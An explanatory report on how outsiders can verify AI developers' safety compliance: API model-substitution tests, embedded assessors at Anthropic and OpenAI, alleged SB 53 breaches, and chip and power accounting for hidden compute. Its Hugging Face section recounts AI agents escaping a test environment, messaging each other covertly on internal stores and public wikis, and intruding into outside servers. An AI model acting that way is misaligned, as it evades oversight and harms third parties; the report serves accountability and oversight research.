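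Honest providers also change how surprising the answers are, for example by adding standing instructions or making the model's word choices more random. These changes tend to affect all the answers together, so the test first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor runs the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and flags a provider only if its count is higher than any of them would normally produce.

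With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that appeared honest. The next table shows how often the test, using 200 requests with ordinary user settings, caught a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, but secretly answered some requests with something else.

| Substitute model | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
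| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting, the test caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time. The exception in the last row matters for safety rules because a developer that quietly serves an older or slightly altered version of its own model is harder to catch than a reseller that uses a competitor's model.

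*API-TAIL* also compared its method with an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues. The older test had done well when every answer came from an altered model, but it never detected a 10% swap in this comparison. The comparison also required it to accept many more legitimate settings, which raises the threshold for an accusation.

False alarms become important when most providers are honest. Suppose that 5 of 100 providers cheat, and a test catches 90% of cheats and falsely flags 7% of honest providers. It would flag about 4 or 5 cheats and 6 or 7 honest providers, so fewer than half of the flagged providers would be cheating. If the auditor tests the flagged providers again with new requests, about 90% of those flagged twice would be cheats, if the errors are independent. But they might not be, because a provider with an unusual but legitimate configuration could fail every time.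 A regulator would therefore still need to ask providers flagged twice for an explanation.

A further problem is that developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights secret. API-TAIL needs the weights to score the answers. Another method, summarised in *DiFR* (2025), needs them to run a local copy of the model, because it compares one answer from the API with about 100 from that copy. The test by Gao and colleagues needs only trusted samples, so an evaluator who examines a model before release could save a few hundred of its answers and later compare them with answers from the public version. Developers update their models often, so a difference might only reflect an announced update, but if no update was announced, the evaluator would have reason to ask the developer about it.

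Stricter checks are possible if the provider cooperates. A computer generates an answer partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. *DiFR* points out that if the provider and the checker share this seed, the output is nearly fixed, so a different model is unlikely to go unnoticed. A provider could also attach a mathematical proof to each answer, but this was far too slow in a 2022 experiment cited by Gao and colleagues, where one proof for a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes.

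Even a perfect identity check would not show a regulator whether the model is dangerous. It also would not replace a test of ability, because two services can write differently and be equally capable. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming problems, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

### What different kinds of access reveal

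An outside tester with an ordinary account can find out how a released model responds to requests. This is enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model can't help with a weapon when it plainly can. But the tester can't learn from the model's answers alone whether the developer ran the tests it promised, kept the model's weights secure or monitored the AI agents it uses internally.

| Access | What a tester can establish | A violation this access could miss |
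|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Whether the model gives dangerous help or behaves badly when asked | A skipped test, if the model happens to be safe |
| Raw reasoning and weights | What the model writes while working out its answer, and abilities that its training to refuse conceals | Weak security or monitoring around the model |
| Training records, test results and monitoring logs | Whether the company ran a test, when it ran it and what it found | Work that nobody recorded |
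| Interviews with staff | Which records exist, what is missing from them and why the company made a decision | Facts that staff do not know or will not tell |

Each kind of access makes up for a weakness in another. A tester with the weights can examine a model thoroughly and still not know whether the company finished its safety tests before the release. The logs could show that in minutes, but only if they are complete, and a tester who has never worked at the company may not know what a complete set looks like. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

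Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company reacts to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates AI models and wants to do this embedded work. But the argument fits the laws, since many promises in a safety framework concern the company's conduct, which nobody can observe by questioning its model.

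Giving testers more access also carries risks. Weights are valuable to thieves, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) warns that some safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing and training. An AI company therefore has legitimate reasons to restrict what testers see and publish. But a company hiding a violation would give the same reasons, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they were sincere.

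### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can't test a model if the company never releases it. Developers use their newest models internally, often for months, to write code and run experiments, and these models can already do harm. According to Apollo Research, outside evaluators usually examine the final version shortly before release, but incidents such as the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development. Even a perfect test of the final version would have come too late to prevent them.

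California receives developers' own summaries of the risks from internal use, but an official who doubts a summary has no product to buy and test. Regulators would have faced the same problem with Volkswagen if they had received only a report about a car that never left the factory grounds.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information. METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. The pilot shows that outside examination of internal models is practical, but it covered a single month, and a company with something to hide could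 have declined to take part.

### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gives the six people equipment and workspace and lets them use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

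Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, by which it means they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows the value and limits of this access. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

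METR could read documents that the public could not. Anthropic had reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it added that it might plausibly be past that factor overall. This was not a violation, but a false safety summary would produce the same kind of difference, and only someone with both versions could notice it.

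The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know the evidence exists but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

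After Anthropic declined to hand over the unredacted report, a committee of the British Parliament asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, made the request in a December 4 letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that publication might harm the company commercially, but argued that this was no reason to keep the report from legislators who would read it in confidence.

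OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject and terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; special rules for what employees say |
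| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

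Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will see training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

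That last condition weakens the arrangement as a way of finding hidden violations. An employee's word may be the only evidence that the company skipped a test, and the company would have to confirm its own breach before the public could read about it. Employees may also find it hard to speak privately. According to NPR, if someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Assessors have no access to Slack, where employees write to each other. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

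Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organization's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot.

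Transluce may examine an internal model but can't publish its findings about that model. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce does not list a regulator among the report's recipients. If the report contained evidence of a breach and the committee kept it private, the violation would remain hidden even though an outside evaluator had found it.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers accept similar delays, because publishing a weakness before the company repairs it can help attackers. The case for a delay is weaker if assessors find that the company broke a rule last year, since no repair can undo that.

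Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and he considers the four organisations credible, but he argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired after he had worked with outside evaluators on the Hugging Face investigation, made a related criticism. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not confined to one specific job. A team that studies reinforcement learning has little reason to ask whether another department skipped a biological-weapons test, but an employee with broad access might find out by accident.

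The right to report refusals makes up for some of these limits. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A regulator with the power to demand documents can use a refusal to decide where to look, though a refusal doesn't prove a violation by itself, because the company may be protecting a trade secret.

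## Contradictions between a company's statements and its observable conduct

People without inside access to an AI company can compare what it promised or declared with what it later published or visibly did. This takes very few resources and doesn't require the company's consent. SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises in their published safety frameworks, so a contradiction can also be evidence that a developer broke the law.

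An outsider can compare a company's binding commitment with the public record that should show whether the company kept it. This is easiest when the commitment is specific. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with two state attorneys general that within a year a second director would sit only on the board of its nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows those agreements, found after ten months that OpenAI had not yet named the second director. The deadline had not passed, but once it did, anyone would be able to check a list of directors to see whether OpenAI had complied.

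OpenAI also promised to review its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, at least once a year. This promise is looser and harder to check, because a review could leave the document unchanged. The public version was 17 months old in September 2026, but that does not prove that OpenAI missed a review.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026.

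OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to apply special safeguards to models with "High" cybersecurity capability, to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project regarded the framework as binding under SB 53. OpenAI then announced in a system card that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing the model.

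OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

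The system card partly supports the critics. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, but also wrote that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Improved autonomy may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, but without a threshold nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI also wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment. If the stricter reading of the framework is right, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

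The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

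This is closer to a disputed reading than to a hidden violation, since OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model. But OpenAI called the interpretation a clarification and published it just when the company needed it. Outsiders have trouble judging such claims. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, observers could not easily distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation.

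### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its safety framework under California law. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of them, it sets out three tiers of severity. At Tier 1 for loss of control, a model can finish complex tasks but works less well than an expert. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control.

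On September 14, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the major models it had released since May. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not mention the tiers.

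OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and frameworks. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. Readers therefore learned about cyber risk, but on a different scale. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so nothing replaced the missing tier for that risk.

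The new framework's wording is weaker than the allegation implies. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". It did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. For harmful manipulation, it defined no tiers and called its approach exploratory, so the missing rating for that risk is easy to defend.

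The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to explain. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, SB 53 required it to publish a summary somewhere. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI could answer the allegation by pointing to another document, because the framework describes a model report separate from the system card.

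As of December 2026, no court had ruled on either allegation. The California Attorney General's investigation, announced in August, concerns the Hugging Face incident, but his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

### Whether a public gap is hidden

Anyone who opens the system cards can see that the tiers are missing, so the omission is not hidden, but someone still has to look. The Midas Project's analysis appeared about three months after the first of the three cards, and California's officials could have made the same comparison in June.

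A visible gap can also be a sign of a hidden violation. An outsider comparing documents can't tell whether a company ran an assessment and left it out of the card, decided an assessment was impracticable, or knowingly skipped one it had promised. Only the last would be a hidden violation, but the comparison gives the Attorney General a specific question to put in a subpoena.

The method fails if the company lies consistently. If a developer prints "Loss of control: Tier 1" in its system card without running any evaluation, the card matches the developer's promise and a watchdog finds no contradiction. The same watchdog would accuse a developer that honestly left the line blank.

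Even the February allegation depended on OpenAI's candour. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule that out. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could have rated the model lower, and outsiders would have had no contradiction to point to.

Vague promises are also hard to contradict. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to working with third parties on evaluations, according to Not For Private Gain. In the newer framework, it wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, so it could consult nobody without breaking that promise. The older framework also applies to models used internally, while the newer one applies mostly to models released to the public. Since SB 53 lets companies choose most of their own commitments, publicly accusing them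 of breaking specific ones may encourage them to write vaguer ones.

SB 53 limits this by requiring developers to publish and justify changes to their frameworks. However, OpenAI narrowed its legal commitments without weakening its Preparedness Framework. It kept that framework and designated a different one for California. Outsiders now have to work out which document contains a promise before they can tell whether breaking it is illegal.

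### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the evidence came from Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company while looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they had escaped from. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in an OpenAI training run start leaving each other messages in an internal software store |
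| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4 to 8 | The agents' activity crashes the store; OpenAI rebuilds it and the agents get back onto the internet |
| July 10 to 12 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
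| July 19 and 20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses AI to pick out suspicious events from its security data. It then used more AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of over 17,000 events. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had informed law enforcement and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company did not know which model was behind it.

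The accounts differ in how much credit they give OpenAI for finding the cause. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. Both accounts fit the published dates. OpenAI's own alert started its investigation, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier, which must have made it easier for OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its own models.

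OpenAI brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, separately investigated why the models had behaved this way. OpenAI's own report showed considerable damage, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

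### Why SB 53 did not require a report

According to Pho, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Reporters described that threshold differently. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, applied the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Fortune (2026) described a lower threshold, met when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injuries or damage.

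The two reports seem to describe different triggers for reporting under the statute. The Hugging Face incident met neither, because the agents took data and credentials but did not physically hurt anyone. The reporting rule apparently did not require OpenAI to tell California about it.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change to the bill.

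SB 53's other duties still applied. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models used internally, which were also at issue in February. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. It is unclear whether that broke a binding promise. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but the company could argue that a model being tested has not been deployed.

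### The official inquiries

In a multistate letter of August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was in fact secure or isolated. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" in its July statement, though it said in the same sentence that models could install software through an internal service. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that this connection meant the environment was never truly sealed off.

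According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of states believes that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The states could investigate under these laws without SB 53, and the laws don't depend on a threshold of 50 casualties. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August.

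California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena in September over what he described as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, a description broad enough to cover more than the Hugging Face break-in. Cheng (2026) reports in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that Bonta called the matter a top priority and said his office was looking "very closely" at both companies. He filed his lawsuit in mid-November, four months after Hugging Face's notice.

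The incident alone does not prove a violation or concealment. A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still lose control of a model whose abilities it had underestimated. OpenAI also admitted responsibility one day after it made the connection, after Hugging Face had said publicly that it did not know whose model was involved. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI concealed the break-in itself.

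What OpenAI knew earlier is less clear. It says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen some of it in May. If so, the company failed to pass a warning on to those leaders. If someone with responsibility understood the danger and concealed it, investigators may find evidence in internal messages. They have a reason to check those messages because an anonymous employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside OpenAI.

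### Traces that outsiders hold

The same agents misbehaved inside and outside OpenAI, and the public learned about the external incident much faster. The agents began exchanging messages in OpenAI's software store on May 12, but the public learned of this only in August, when OpenAI chose to disclose it. Their break-in at Hugging Face became public within a week. Hugging Face had its own logs, a security team to read them and a strong reason to find out what had happened.

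Traces on poorly watched websites went unnoticed for longer. On September 4, four researchers reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while working on a web research test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about the activity on one of the wikis, a German one.

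Volunteers then searched for more and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters reported that investigators found traces on sites including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. The owners of those two sites did not reply to Reuters' questions. Anyone could have read the messages, but few people had a reason to visit the sites.

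Identifying the company is another obstacle. Axios cautioned that much of what the volunteers found had not been independently confirmed, and that most of the new sites had not yet been traced to a particular company. By September 10, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and had promised a framework for disclosing similar events. Hugging Face had faced the same problem despite having far better records. It could describe the attack in detail, but the public learned from OpenAI who was responsible.

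Publicity about one incident can also lead companies to disclose others. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Like the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the attack brought extra scrutiny to companies that had not been under suspicion.

A skipped safety test leaves no comparable trail. If a developer never checks whether its model can help with biological weapons, there is no intruder for another company to find on its servers and there are no messages for a volunteer to find on a wiki. Better containment will make some active misconduct equally hard for outsiders to see. A properly sealed test environment protects companies like Hugging Face, but it leaves the developer as the only one who knows what its models tried to do inside.

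## Hidden computing: accounting for chips, electricity and buildings

A developer can seal a model off from the internet, but the model still runs on chips that a factory made, in a building that draws power and gives off heat. Chipmakers, customs offices and power companies keep records of the chips and electricity for their own reasons. An investigator can check those records for signs of more computing than a company or country has declared.

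Most research on hidden computing concerns a proposed treaty to limit AI training, under which running an undeclared data centre would be a violation. The same detection methods apply to US export controls, which people break by smuggling chips to forbidden buyers, and to the FLOP thresholds that determine which developers AI laws cover.

### Material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare the material that should be at a site with the material they find there. The glossary entry in the US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula, which in plain words is

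material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg at the end of the year, according to its records. If inspectors find only 108 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for.

At a site that handles countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the answer should be zero, and anything else points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. A plant that processes powders and liquids will almost always have a gap, because every measurement is slightly wrong. Inspectors therefore combine the uncertainties of all four terms. If the combined uncertainty is 3 kg, a gap of 2 kg could be measurement error alone, so inspectors would not notice if someone stole 2 kg.

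### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

The formula needs an opening stock, and the inspected country declares that figure itself when inspections begin. North Korea's inspection agreement took effect on April 10, 1992, and the country submitted its first report on May 4, according to the IAEA. North Korean officials showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said it was all they had separated from spent reactor fuel, and that they had done this only once, in 1990, according to the United Nations. *North Korean plutonium production* notes that 100 grams is too little for even a crude bomb.

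Inspectors had to check whether North Korea's report was both correct and complete. According to an IAEA report, they sampled the plutonium and liquid waste that North Korea said came from the 1990 operation. The agency also analysed material from the shielded rooms where North Korea had handled radioactive fuel.

The samples could be dated because some plutonium decays into another element, americium-241. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so a sample with more americium relative to its plutonium was separated earlier. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date.

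The physicians' group IPPNW (2023) reports that the amounts of americium differed, and that the IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the declared plutonium and the waste also did not match. North Korea denied the charge.

The IAEA had shown that the declaration was false without finding any hidden plutonium. But according to the United Nations, the undeclared amount could have been grams or kilograms, and the IAEA could not tell which without further investigation.

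### Tracing the world's AI chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) applies similar accounting to AI chips. Chips can be counted, so in principle the records should balance exactly. Production is also unusually easy to follow because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips require, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

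The closing stock is much harder to establish because nobody has counted the chips in every data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on figures from the research group Epoch AI, which used public records to trace chips to their owners.

| Frontier AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Not traced to a company, attributed to China | 1.12 million |
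| Not traced to a company, other owners | 3.36 million |

About 4.5 million chips, or 22%, are left over. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, since some belong to smaller companies that are already known. They estimate that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, since a cluster can't contain more chips than are missing.

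The figure of one million is an estimate based on judgment. Koopmanschap and Barten also write that the number of chips without a known owner could range from hundreds of thousands to millions.

Even a small part of that remainder would be enough for a serious violation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that speed, 10,000 chips, or 1% of the missing million, would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Chip accounting can therefore rule out an enormous secret project, but it can miss a smaller one that is still dangerous.

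Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 3 million frontier chips, about 15% of the world's total, to particular buildings, although it looked only for large buildings. If a known owner secretly lent or resold some chips, the totals in the table would not change.

This is the difficulty with smuggling. A smuggler can buy chips legally, name an acceptable buyer on the export papers and send them somewhere else. The seller's records then balance, and the discrepancy appears only when someone compares them with another source. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest several comparisons:

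- Customs officials can compare a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres.
- Banks can flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and investigators can check those payments against customs records.
- Inspectors can visit buyers. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks arms sales before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery.

Smugglers can respond by buying through shell companies, and a government can avoid the trade by making its own chips or using older ones. Visits are harder to defeat than paperwork checks, because a false buyer has to show the chips. Wasil and colleagues also propose paying insiders for verified information.

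### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

Investigators can also look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed which methods would find data centres of four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100 chip). The table shows their results for data centres that the operator makes no effort to hide.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What investigators need |
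|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | No cooperation |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to the airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Help from power companies |
| Information gathering | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Varies by source |

Information gathering draws on building permits, sales records, company documents, interviews and whistleblowers. It still partly works for the smallest sites because it doesn't depend on how the building looks, but these sites employ fewer people and leave less paperwork.

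Satellite images can reveal a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but this method fails somewhere between that size and 1,000. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and must shed the same amount of heat. That usually takes a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. The building may cover just 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several looks odd.

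An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can cool them with the same air-cooled machines that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and can use ordinary air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

A test of Joshua Clymer's software for identifying data centres in satellite images supports this account. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed every smaller one. But the sample included only four smaller ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

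If an operator tries to hide a data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites, aircraft and electricity records to work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at the three smaller sizes. The operator could build underground, generate its own electricity or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, pump the heat into a large body of water. Some people have proposed putting the data centre itself under water, but it is unclear whether anyone could do that at the scale needed to train a frontier model, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

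Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could probably enforce a pause as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If that number falls to 1,000, satellites will no longer be enough to find a violator.

### What electricity use can reveal

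A developer could also avoid large buildings by splitting a training run among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites exchange updates from time to time. Parshall examined whether American power companies could find such sites, starting with groups of 16 H100 chips, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

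Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt (kW). Cooling adds roughly 60%, so a 16-chip site uses about 26 kW. That is as much as 20 average American households use, which makes the site practically impossible to hide in a home.

A site with its own commercial meter is also conspicuous because it runs day and night. A customer's load factor is its average electricity use divided by its peak use. A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site's is close to 1. The operator could switch the chips off at night to imitate an office, but would then need twice as many chips to do the same work.

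About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. Parshall checked 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW to see how many ordinary buildings would look like a training site. Six of them, or 0.8%, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, the share was only 0.002%. If these shares also held for buildings averaging 25 to 50 kW, inspectors would have to rule out about 7,000 ordinary buildings using the measured share, but fewer than 20 using the modelled share. Most of the measured buildings belonged to universities and public bodies, so the measured share may not represent the country.

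Training also makes power use rise and fall regularly, because the chips all compute at the same time and then draw less power while they exchange results. In one recorded job on 16 chips, their combined power rose to about 11 kW and fell to 8.6 kW roughly every ten seconds. Most commercial meters record only an average for every 15 minutes or hour, so detecting this pattern requires faster instruments.

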